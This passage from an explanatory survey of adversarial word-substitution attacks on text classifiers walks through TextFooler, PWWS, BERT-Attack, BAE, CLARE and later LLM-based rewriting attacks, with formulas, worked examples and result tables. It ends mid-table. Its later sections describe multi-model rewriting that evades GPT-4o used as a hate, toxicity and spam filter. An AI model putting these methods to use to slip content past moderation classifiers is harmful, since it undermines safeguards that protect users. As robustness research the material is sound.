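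The larger change is in how GAversary finds replacements. It hides the word, uses up to four words on either side to estimate a vector for the gap, and considers the words whose counter-fitted vectors are closest to that estimate. It keeps the one that changes the prediction most. It has no language-model filter and does not require the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original.

On MR, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, using 133 queries on average, and an LSTM's from 77.9% to 7.0%, using 89. It changed about 20% of the words, nearly twice as many as the two other attacks tested. One likely reason is that each text in the first generation has up to five swaps, a quarter of the words in an average MR review, and the fitness measure does not penalise extra swaps. On AG's News, where the texts are about twice as long, it changed about 12% of the words and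 lowered BERT's accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

Singh and colleagues hoped that using context would produce more plausible replacements, but the published examples are mixed. In one review, GAversary sensibly replaced "tears" with "crying". In the same sentence, it changed "over the screen" to "over per screen", although it is not supposed to change words as common as "the".

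## How does TextFooler pick and replace words?

TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the classifier relies on. It then replaces those words with near-synonyms, starting with the most important, until the prediction changes. Unlike a genetic search, it works on a single copy of the text and never undoes a swap. Two earlier greedy attacks also used near-synonyms but had other methods for choosing which word to change next.

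### Trying every swap at every step

In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) tried every permitted one-word change instead of ranking the words. Their attack draws replacements from each word's 15 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings and keeps the change that most raises the score of the wrong class. It repeats these steps until that score reaches 0.7 or half of the words have changed.

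The attack must keep the average of the text's word vectors close to the original average, and keep the text's probability under a language model within a factor of about 7.4 of the original's. The average is a weak test for long texts, because one swap in a 150-word review moves it by only 1/150 of the distance between the two words' vectors.

On Yelp reviews, the attack lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 95.3% to 24.0%, while swaps picked at random lowered it only to 94.5%. But with 15 candidates for each word, the attack may need 2,280 queries to choose a single swap in an average review.

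Some swaps also changed the reviewer's meaning. In an attack on a naive Bayes classifier, "the second worst thai food" became "the second largest thai food", and "chewy" meat became "succulent".

### PWWS weighs each swap by the word's importance

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS, which needs only one round of queries to choose all its swaps. It takes the replacements from WordNet and works in four steps:

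1. For each word, try all its WordNet synonyms in the original text. Keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct class most, and call the fall ΔP.
2. Compute each word's saliency, S. This is DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score, the fall in the same probability when the unknown token replaces the word.
3. Give each word the score H below.
4. Make the chosen swaps in descending order of H until the prediction changes.

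The score for the i-th word is

Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ × exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ),

where the sum runs over all the words in the text. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. The table shows how it works for the three-word review "funny, strange film", with invented probabilities.

| Word | Best swap | ΔP | Saliency | Weight | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | comical | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.041 |
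| strange | unusual | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.092 |
| film | picture | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.014 |

PWWS replaces "strange" first, although "funny" has the higher saliency, because replacing "strange" lowers the probability of the correct label three times as much. Saliency affects the order only mildly, since a word with a saliency of 0.50 gets just 1.35 times the weight of one with 0.20. Even the largest possible difference, between 1 and −1, changes the weight by a factor of 7.4.

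Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with other ways of choosing swaps from the same synonym lists. The table shows the share of words each attack changed and the accuracy on IMDB afterward.

| Attack | CNN accuracy | Words changed | LSTM accuracy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.6% | – | 84.9% | – |
| Random synonyms | 45.4% | 22.0% | 37.8% | 17.8% |
| Best synonyms, in reading order | 10.0% | 15.1% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
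| Best synonyms, by saliency | 9.6% | 14.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| PWWS | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Ranking words by saliency did no better than going through the review from start to finish. One reason may be that saliency measures the effect of removing a word, whereas a synonym keeps some of the evidence that word provided. A very important word may have no synonym that changes the model's prediction.

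PWWS was less effective on news. It lowered a word-level CNN's accuracy on AG's News from 90.6% to 56.7% by changing 16.8% of the words. Ren and colleagues did not test it on BERT.

### Synonyms with the wrong sense, and swapped names

WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS does not check which sense the text uses. The results can be bad: the random baseline turned "a small love story" into "a belittled honey taradiddle". PWWS replaces fewer words, but it chooses the synonyms that change the model's score most, which may be the ones with a different tone. In one review, it changed "this movie was funny as hell" to "laughable as hell", and the LSTM's output went from 97% positive to 75% negative. "Laughable" is usually an insult, so the change in output was partly justified.

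PWWS also replaces named entities, such as people, places and organisations. One candidate replacement is the most frequent entity of the same type that never occurs in training texts of the correct class. In a World news item, for example, PWWS could replace a country with a place that appears only in stories on other topics, which gives the model direct evidence for a wrong class.

Ren and colleagues say that such a swap changes the meaning only slightly. That may be true of a minor character's name in a film review, but changing the country in a news item changes the event it reports. In one film review, PWWS replaced a number in "i gave this movie 1/10" with 7, probably under this rule, which changed the reviewer's rating. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that does not replace named entities because doing so is likely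 to alter the meaning.

*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still takes its synonyms from WordNet, but it uses LIME to choose which words to replace. LIME explains a single prediction by testing altered copies of the input. One of the paper's examples of a synonym swap changes only the capitalization, from "Average" to "average".

### How TextFooler ranks words by deletion

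Unlike PWWS, TextFooler ranks the words before considering any replacements. It then works down the ranking, looking for replacements for one word at a time, and stops when the prediction changes.

Let F_Y(X) be the model's score for the correct class Y, and let X∖wᵢ be the text without the word wᵢ. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion, the word's importance is the fall in the score:

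Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ).

If the deletion changes the prediction to another class, Z, the importance also includes the rise in the score for Z:

Iᵢ = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X)].

Suppose a model gives a news item scores of 0.60 for World and 0.20 for Business. Deleting one word lowers World to 0.35, which is still the highest score, so that word's importance is 0.25. Deleting another word lowers World only to 0.40 but raises Business to 0.45, which changes the prediction. That word's importance is the drop in World plus the rise in Business, 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, so TextFooler tries it first.

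When there are only two classes, the extra term never changes the word ranking. Any deletion that changes the prediction must then push the correct class's probability below 0.5, so it already lowers that probability more than any deletion that leaves the prediction unchanged.

After ranking the words, TextFooler removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking. The released code's stop-word list, which TextAttack reproduces, also includes "not", "no" and "never", so TextFooler cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing those words.

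*TextFool*, an earlier draft of the paper by Jin, Jin and colleagues, describes ranking words by replacing each one with the unknown token instead of deleting it. The draft and the final paper report identical accuracies, perturbation rates and query counts in every test except BERT on Yelp. Two different rankings are unlikely to produce exactly the same numbers, so one of the descriptions probably does not match the experiment.

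### How TextFooler chooses a replacement

TextFooler then takes the words in order of importance and does the following for each one:

1. Find up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compute the sentence similarity score with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Discard candidates that do not score above a threshold, ε.
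4. Query the target model with each text that is left.
5. If any candidate changes the prediction, choose the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stop.
6. Otherwise, choose the candidate that lowers the score for the correct class most, provided that it does lower it, and go on to the next word.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the prediction. It can change any number of words, so it may replace most of the original wording when the prediction is hard to change.

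TextAttack's developers found that the released code is more permissive than the paper in two of these steps. It accepts neighbours with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and it lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The paper gives no value for ε. According to the developers, the code sets it to 0.5 but does not divide an angle by π as it should, which makes the check stricter than it looks. A candidate passes if the vectors of the two texts are at most 0.5 radians apart, or a cosine similarity of at least about 0.88.

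### From "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances"

The paper's best-known example is a negative film review from the MR dataset: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed it to "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The target was an LSTM. MIT News reported in February 2020 that the model classified the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly.

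Jin and colleagues publish only the two sentences. The table below uses invented scores and an invented order of importance to show how the attack could have turned one into the other.

| Word | Candidates that pass the checks, with the resulting negative score | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| (original review) | 0.90 | |
| contrived | engineered 0.74, fabricated 0.81 | engineered |
| totally | fully 0.61, entirely 0.66, utterly 0.73 | fully |
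| situations | circumstances 0.44, instances 0.41 | circumstances |

For "contrived" and "totally", no candidate brings the negative score below 0.5, so TextFooler picks the candidate that gives the lowest score for each word. For "situations", both candidates change the prediction. "Instances" lowers the score further, but TextFooler picks "circumstances" because it keeps the sentence closer in meaning to the original.

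The altered review is still readable and negative, mainly because "estranged from reality" is unchanged. But it is a little milder, since reviewers criticize a plot as "contrived" much more often than as "engineered". TextFooler also changed three of the 12 words (25%), more than the average of 14.9% per review that it changed to fool this model.

### How the meaning can drift

The paper describes the similarity check in two ways. In the prose, TextFooler compares each candidate text with the source text, but in the pseudocode it compares the candidate with the current version of the text, which already contains the earlier swaps. TextAttack's implementation of the attack follows the pseudocode.

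The difference matters when there are several swaps. An attack could change "a warm family drama" (an invented example) to "a hot family drama", then "a hot household drama", then "a hot household tragedy". Each version differs from the one before by a single near-synonym, but the last means something quite different from the original.

The threshold in the released code allows each swap to turn the text's vector by up to 0.5 radians. If three swaps all turned it in the same direction, its cosine similarity to the source would fall from 1 to 0.88, then to 0.54, and then to 0.07. A comparison with the source would have rejected the text after the second swap, at 0.54. Real swaps seldom all turn the vector in the same direction, but the pseudocode has no check to prevent it.

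When several candidates change the prediction, TextFooler picks the one whose text is most similar to the source, but that text does not have to reach a minimum similarity. However, TextFooler replaces each word at most once, so it avoids the original genetic attack's chains of synonyms.

### Long film reviews and short news items

Jin and colleagues attacked a word-level CNN, a word-level LSTM and BERT, using 1,000 randomly chosen test items from each dataset. The average IMDB film review is five times as long as the average AG's News item, which makes the two datasets a useful contrast. The number of words changed, shown in the table, is the perturbation rate multiplied by the average length.

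| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% (about 8) | 524 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% (about 11) | 666 |
| IMDB, BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% (about 13) | 1,134 |
| AG's News, CNN | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% (about 7) | 228 |
| AG's News, LSTM | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% (about 8) | 273 |
| AG's News, BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% (about 9) | 357 |

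TextFooler lowered accuracy about equally on film reviews and news items, and it changed a similar number of words in each, eight or nine. That is a small part of a film review but a fifth of a news item, so the altered news items were less similar to their originals. Against BERT, the average sentence similarity score was 0.86 for film reviews and 0.57 for news items.

It is therefore most important to check whether readers still understood the text in the same way for AG's News, but Jin and colleagues asked people to judge only examples from MR and SNLI. They also say that TextFooler changed ten words or fewer in each IMDB review, but by their own figures the average could be that low only for the CNN.

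TextFooler makes more queries on longer texts, but fewer per word. Against BERT, it made 5.3 queries per word on IMDB reviews and 8.3 on the shorter AG's News articles. It deletes each word once to rank them all, but it tests replacements only until the prediction changes, and a long review usually has enough vulnerable words near the top of the ranking. The exhaustive search of Kuleshov and colleagues could need 3,225 queries to choose its first swap in an average IMDB review.

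Jin and colleagues report a 97.8% success rate for TextFooler against an LSTM on Yelp, compared with 74.8% for the earlier attack by Kuleshov and colleagues. However, the two attacks were run on different LSTMs, and the earlier one could change at most half of the words.

Comparisons with PWWS have a similar problem. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) lists results for both attacks against an LSTM on IMDB. PWWS lowers accuracy to 2.0% by changing 3.38% of the words, and TextFooler lowers it to 0.3% by changing 5.1%. These figures exactly match those in the original papers, which attacked models with different architectures and starting accuracies. They show that both attacks defeat an LSTM on long reviews, but not which is better.

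### How much the ranking and the similarity check matter

Jin and colleagues tested the importance ranking by picking the words to replace at random instead. They kept the perturbation rate and the rules for choosing replacements the same. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
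| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

The ranking helps when the attacker can change only a few words. In an average MR review, the random version gets about three attempts, many of them on words that hardly affect the sentiment. The test does not show how well random choice would do if it could continue until the prediction changed, as the full attack does. When Ren and colleagues replaced words in reading order, without a limit on the number of changes, the attack did as well as one that ranked the words by saliency.

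Removing the similarity check had a smaller effect. BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack changed slightly fewer words (14.8% instead of 16.7%) and made fewer queries (131 instead of 166). The average similarity score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 13.6% to 11.2%.

The check catches some bad candidates. In the phrase "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the check and with "mise", a word most readers would not know, when it didn't. In another review, "their computer animated faces are very expressive", it replaced "expressive" with "diction" without the check and "affective" with it. "Affective" is an adjective, but it is the wrong word, and the altered sentence also contains the grammatical error "face are".

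These examples suggest that the Universal Sentence Encoder is better at rejecting nonsense than at confirming that two words are synonyms. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* cites earlier work that found the encoder insensitive to mismatched synonyms and even to antonyms.

On SNLI, removing the similarity check made almost no difference. BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the average similarity score fell from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues think the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. A simpler explanation may be that most of these sentences were never checked. TextAttack's version skips the check for texts of fewer than 15 words, and SNLI sentences average eight, so this would be the case if the original code does the same.

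### The errors that TextFooler makes

Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in their adversarial examples:

- **Wrong word sense.** "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Evidence can show or testify to something, but nobody testifies money.
- **Broken grammar.** "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".
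- **Changed content.** In an SNLI pair, the first sentence says that a kid with a red hat is running, and the second says that a kid is running. If the attack changes the second "kid" to "girl", the second sentence no longer follows from the first.

The part-of-speech filter should have stopped "motorcycle" from replacing a verb. Jin and colleagues point out that "biking" can also be a noun, which could have misled the software that labels parts of speech. The released code also lets nouns replace verbs, so it would allow the swap even if the label was right.

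The "girl" example casts the most doubt on the reported success rates. The correct label has changed from entailment to neutral, so a model that predicts "neutral" is right, but its prediction counts as an error.

Kuleshov and colleagues had already seen much the same errors. Their attack changed "isis claim responsibility for shooting" to "isis petition responsibility for shooting" in one example and to "responsibility for filming" in another. It also changed "republicans backing Trump" to "republicans backing Obama". Both their attack and TextFooler draw candidate words from counter-fitted embeddings, which give each word one vector for all its senses.

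Maheshwary and colleagues say this happens because TextFooler and PWWS look for synonyms using only the word itself, not the sentence around it. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "This film is a portrait of grace in this world" to "This film is a spitting of grace in this universe". "Spitting" may be a neighbour of "portrait" because of the phrase "spitting image", but it makes no sense here. Researchers still use TextFooler's output to study how people react to altered text. *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) includes it among its examples of text that may look suspicious to a reader.

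## How do BERT-Attack and similar methods use a language model to propose words?

BERT-Attack and similar methods take replacement words from a masked language model instead of a list of synonyms. The model predicts words from the surrounding text, so the candidates depend on the sentence. TextFooler instead starts with the same near-synonyms for a word in every sentence, which is how it could replace "shows" with "testify".

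*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses the sentence "The restaurant service was poor" to illustrate the problem. A method that ignores the rest of the sentence may replace "poor" with "broke", which means poor only in the sense of having no money. A language model is more likely to suggest "terrible".

### How BERT-Attack collects its candidates

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, use one copy of BERT to attack another that has been fine-tuned as a classifier. Their attack ranks the words much as TextFooler does, but it replaces each word with BERT's mask symbol instead of deleting it. It keeps only a set percentage of the words, starting from the top of the ranking, and then looks for replacements:

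1. Run BERT once on the whole original text, with no word hidden. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a score at every position. Keep the K highest-scoring words at each position.
2. Take the most important word and discard any stop words among its K candidates. For sentiment tasks, also discard its antonyms, using a dictionary.
3. Query the target model with the remaining candidates and work down the ranking greedily, as TextFooler does, but stop at the first candidate that changes the prediction.

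A masked language model normally predicts hidden words, but BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place. Li, Ma and colleagues explain why with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack hid "cat", "dog" would fit just as well. With "cat" visible, BERT's predictions tend to stay closer to that word's meaning.

Leaving the words visible also saves time, because one run of BERT on the full text gives candidates for every word. Hiding 20 words one at a time would take 20 runs. However, BERT predicts all the candidates from the original text, so two replacements may each fit the original sentence but not each other.

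BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and BERT-Attack has to replace all the pieces together. If a word has three pieces and BERT proposes K = 10 candidates for each, there are 10³, or 1,000, combinations. The attack keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Computing perplexity requires running BERT on the combinations, so the paper's claim that the attack runs the language model only once holds only for words that BERT keeps whole.

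### Results against TextFooler

The table shows the results on fine-tuned BERT, whose accuracy before the attacks was 90.9% on IMDB and 95.6% on Yelp. Li, Ma and colleagues ran the genetic attack on only 50 IMDB reviews, so its IMDB figures are rough.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% (about 9) | 454 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% (about 13) | 1,134 |
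| IMDB | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% (about 11) | 6,493 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% (about 6) | 273 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% (about 20) | 743 |
| Yelp | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% (about 16) | 6,137 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler did, but it made fewer than half as many queries and changed far fewer words, especially on Yelp. It was also faster, taking 16.0 seconds for an average IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582 (about 43 minutes) for the genetic attack. TextFooler runs a sentence encoder on its candidates, while most of BERT-Attack's running time goes to querying the target model.

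BERT-Attack changed fewer words than TextFooler, but its texts were not much more similar to the originals. On IMDB, the average sentence similarity score was 0.86 for both methods. On a dataset of fake and genuine news articles averaging 885 words, BERT-Attack changed about 10 words and TextFooler about 104, yet the scores were 0.81 and 0.76. Each BERT-Attack replacement therefore seems to change a text more than each TextFooler replacement, which is plausible because BERT-Attack does not require a replacement to be a synonym or even the same part of speech. Part of its advantage may come from this freedom rather than from its use of context.

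TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy more than BERT-Attack did on the short second sentences of SNLI pairs (to 4.0%, compared with 7.4%), but it changed more of the words (18.5%, compared with 12.4%). Li, Ma and colleagues suspect that very short sentences give a language model too little context, and suggest combining their method with synonym lists.

### How much each part contributes

Li, Ma and colleagues tested the importance ranking by attacking the second sentences of MultiNLI pairs, on which BERT's original accuracy was 85.1%. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, 20.2% when it chose words at random, and 27.2% when it started with the least important. The ranking helps, but BERT misclassified most pairs even when the attack started with the least important words. These sentences average only 11 words, so the attack can try replacing many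 of the words in each.

Replacing words that BERT splits into pieces had a smaller effect. When the attack skipped these words, BERT's accuracy on Yelp was 7.1% instead of 5.1%, and the attack took 14.2 seconds per IMDB review instead of 16.0.

The success rate rose with K because the attack had more candidates to try. The similarity scores fell by less than 2%, so Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that the additional candidates were all reasonable. That conclusion depends on the sentence encoder giving lower scores to candidates that change the meaning, which it often fails to do. Discarding candidates to which BERT assigned a low probability made little difference. On IMDB, the attack then needed 440 queries instead of 454, and BERT's accuracy after the attack was 12.4% instead of 11.4%.

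### BAE can insert words

BAE, also from April 2020, ranks words by deleting them, as TextFooler does. It then hides a word in the text, including any earlier changes, and takes BERT's 50 best predictions. Unlike BERT-Attack, it checks each candidate with the Universal Sentence Encoder, requiring a similarity of at least 0.8. A replacement must also be the same part of speech as the original word.

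BAE can also insert a mask symbol to the left or right of an important word and use BERT to fill it in. In one example, "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". All the original words remain, but the classifier changed its prediction from positive to negative.

The table shows BERT's accuracy under four versions of the attack. The last version first replaces a word and then inserts another beside it.

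| Attack | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.0% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 27.0% | 32.0% | 30.7% |
| BAE, replace only | 31.0% | 46.0% | 44.1% |
| BAE, insert only | 25.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| BAE, replace or insert | 16.0% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| BAE, replace and insert | 12.0% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

BAE was weaker than TextFooler when it only replaced words. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT may have little effect on a classifier that started from the same parameters. But BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack BERT classifiers, and it did better than TextFooler on reviews. BAE's stricter checks may be a better explanation.

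On MR, the version of the attack that could either replace or insert a word fooled BERT on 24.3% of sentences where replacement alone failed and 12.9% of sentences where insertion alone failed. Fooling BERT required both kinds of edit on 5.7% of sentences.

Insertion also raised the similarity scores, which averaged 0.93 on IMDB, compared with 0.84 for replacement. But the encoder may give high scores because the original words remain, even though a single inserted word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan caution that, in their own results, texts made by both replacing and inserting words scored higher than texts made by replacing alone, but people found them less natural.

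### CLARE chooses the edit and the position together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE in September 2020. It takes its words from a small version of RoBERTa, a masked language model closely related to BERT, and has three kinds of edit:

- Replace hides one word and fills the gap, as in changing "fantastic" to "amazing".
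- Insert adds a word between two others, as in changing "I recommend" to "I highly recommend".
- Merge hides two neighbouring words and fills the gap with one, as in changing "New York" to "Seattle" or just "York". CLARE uses it only in noun phrases, which helps keep the grammar correct.

For each edit, CLARE considers every word z that satisfies two conditions:

p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ.

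Here x is the original text, x̃ is the text with the gap, and x̃_z is the text with z in the gap. The first condition requires the language model to give z a high enough probability, and the second requires the new text to be similar enough to the original. Among the words that meet both conditions, CLARE picks the one that gives the correct label the lowest probability under the target model.

CLARE does this for all three edits at every position and keeps the best edit at each. It then applies these edits in order of their effect until the prediction changes. BERT-Attack and BAE rank positions before generating replacements, so they may start with an important word that has no good replacement. CLARE avoids this problem but needs more queries. With a hypothetical 20 candidates for each edit at each position, a 46-word news item would require 46 × 3 × 20 = 2,760 queries before CLARE changed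 anything.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on BERT using news items from AG's News, which had an average perplexity of 62.8 before any changes. They also tested a version of TextFooler that uses the language model GPT-2 to reject candidate words that don't fit the sentence.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 |
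| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 |

The best evidence for using a language model to propose words comes from the filtered version of TextFooler, in which GPT-2 could reject synonyms but couldn't supply a word when none on the list fit. The filter cut the success rate by more than half, and the remaining texts were still less fluent than those from BERT-Attack or CLARE.

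The success rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are well below the 87% and 89% implied by their developers' results on AG's News, so the conditions must have differed. CLARE's lead was smaller on Yelp, where it succeeded on 79.7% of reviews, against 77.0% for TextFooler and 71.8% for BERT-Attack.

When CLARE used only one type of edit on AG's News, inserting had the highest success rate (68.1%), followed by replacing (66.7%) and merging (47.2%). CLARE made 64% of its replacements on nouns, probably because nouns reveal a news item's topic. It could also change words that TextFooler could not, such as "cybersecurity", which is missing from TextFooler's embeddings.

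### Fluent does not mean faithful

Li, Ma and colleagues argue that a masked language model produces fluent sentences that preserve most of the meaning. The claim about fluency has good support, but a fluent sentence does not necessarily preserve the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may suggest replacing "good" with "bad" because "bad" also fits the gap well.

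CLARE's results show that attack texts can become less similar to the originals without becoming less fluent. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the similarity condition, the average similarity score fell from 0.76 to 0.70, but perplexity, a measure of fluency, hardly changed (from 86.0 to 86.8).

BERT-Attack's antonym filter applies only to sentiment tasks, and it cannot catch a word that weakens a statement without reversing it. Li, Ma and colleagues concede that some candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. Their examples vary in quality. In one negative film review, replacing "story" with "plot", a change that barely affects the meaning, was enough to make BERT predict a positive label. In another example, "highly recommend" became "inordinately recommend", which suggests that the reviewer was too enthusiastic.

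An example from MultiNLI is more doubtful. The first sentence is "Some rooms have balconies", and the second states that all of the rooms do. The correct label is contradiction, because people usually take "some" to mean "not all". BERT-Attack changed "Some" to "Many", and the model switched to neutral. The new sentence is fluent but makes a different claim about how many rooms have balconies. "Many" also suggests "not all", so contradiction may still be the better label, but neutral is not a serious error.

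CLARE's insertions can also change a text's meaning. In one MultiNLI pair, a woman snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened", and the second sentence says that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. CLARE inserted "unexpected", so the first sentence ended "but nothing unexpected happened". The spell may now have worked as she expected, so there was some justification for the classifier's switch from neutral to contradiction.

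The problem is less serious when the label depends only on the general topic. For a news item about the resignation of the US government's "cybersecurity chief", CLARE's candidates for merging the two words into one included "scientist" and "secretary". Either word would change who resigned, but the item would probably still belong under technology.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give the most critical estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They combined human ratings of individual word swaps with a probabilistic analysis of four word substitution attacks on BERT, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

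### Training the proposer on the target

BERT-Attack proposes the same words whichever model it attacks. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the proposer to its target. During training, the attack replaces random words, measures how far the target model's confidence in the correct label falls, and makes successful replacements more likely. It needs no gradients from the target and adjusts only about 0.6 million of the proposer's 109.5 million parameters.

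The reward for an altered text is

r = α × (fall in confidence) + (1 − α) × (sentence similarity score),

where α sets the balance between fooling the model and preserving the meaning. Chen and colleagues chose α = 1 for their final tests, so the proposer received no reward for preserving meaning.

On MultiNLI, the trained attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 0.9% with an average of 15 queries. The untrained version lowered it to 3.0% with 14, so training accounts for a fairly small part of the drop. The query counts exclude queries made during training.

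The reported perturbation rates are hard to compare with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues report 5.1% for SNLI, where the attack edits only the second sentence. That sentence averages eight words, so changing even one would be 12.5%, and they probably counted the words of the first sentence too.

Training on the target can also make the attack's text less fluent. In one example, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with a letter, producing "peopleg", and BERT's prediction changed from entailment to neutral. The attack has no grammar check to prevent this, so some of its edits resemble DeepWordBug's typos.

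### Rewriting whole texts

Large language models can rewrite an entire message instead of filling one gap at a time. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, use several of them together to attack chat models that act as classifiers. Their attack sees only the predicted label and repeats this cycle after each failure, for up to eight rounds of feedback:

1. One model explains why the target gave its label.
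2. A second turns the explanation into instructions for avoiding that label.
3. A third rewrites the text according to the instructions.
4. A fourth scores how similar the new text is to the original.

The attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o on 96.8% of hateful or offensive posts, 75.0% of toxic comments and 51.5% of spam text messages. It cost about seven US cents per text on average. A simpler version, in which one model does the first three jobs, cost about 1.5 cents but succeeded on only 25.3% of the spam text messages.

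Sultana and colleagues found that many rewrites weakened the original. Hateful and toxic texts became less aggressive, and spam messages often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. Some rewritten fake news contained invented scenarios, but the similarity model still gave it a high score. A classifier may be right to accept a toxic comment once a rewrite has removed the insult.

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that look up evidence and then judge a political claim true or false. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the first model's instructions after each failure, with at most ten queries per claim. Their attack fooled three modern systems on 20% to 40% of claims, while CLARE fooled them on at most 3.9%. The comparison puts CLARE at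 a disadvantage, because it needs class scores and so had to attack a substitute model instead of the real systems.

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and used more words such as "might" and "reportedly". These words can change the correct verdict in a fact check, since a false claim that something happened may become a true claim that it reportedly happened. GPT-4o checked that each rewrite kept the core claim, and each rewrite also had to meet thresholds on two similarity measures. Bethany and colleagues set these thresholds using human judgements of 200 other pairs but left human evaluation of the successful rewrites to future work.

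## How vulnerable did LSTMs and BERT prove to be?

On IMDB film reviews, most published attacks fooled LSTMs and BERT on at least 85% of the reviews the models had classified correctly. BERT was usually harder to attack, requiring more word changes and more queries. Even so, TextFooler turned at least four fifths of BERT's correct answers into errors on every dataset its developers tried.

### From accuracy to success rate

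Some papers report an attack success rate, and others report only the model's accuracy before and after the attack. The second kind of result converts to the first:

success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

TextFooler lowered an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%, so it succeeded on 99.7% of the reviews the model had originally classified correctly. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85.0%.

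The success rates that Jin and colleagues report for TextFooler, such as 97.8% on Yelp and 95.8% on SNLI, match the formula above, although they define the rate differently, as wrong predictions divided by adversarial examples. Subtracting the accuracy after the attack from 100% would give 97.9% and 96.5%.

The conversion to a success rate assumes that an attack skips any text the model already misclassifies. DeepWordBug's algorithm doesn't check for this and misspells 20 words in every review, which may correct some wrong predictions. Such corrections raise the accuracy after the attack, so the formula gives only a minimum success rate. For a bidirectional LSTM whose accuracy fell from 86.7% to 25.8%, the minimum is 70.2%. If the typos had corrected every prediction that was originally wrong, the true rate would be 85.6%.

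The table lists the IMDB results first, then three attacks on other datasets that earlier sections described. Where a row gives two accuracies, the success rate is calculated from them.

| Attack | Target model | Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | LSTM | IMDB | 86.3%, 41.6% | at least 51.8% | 9.3% |
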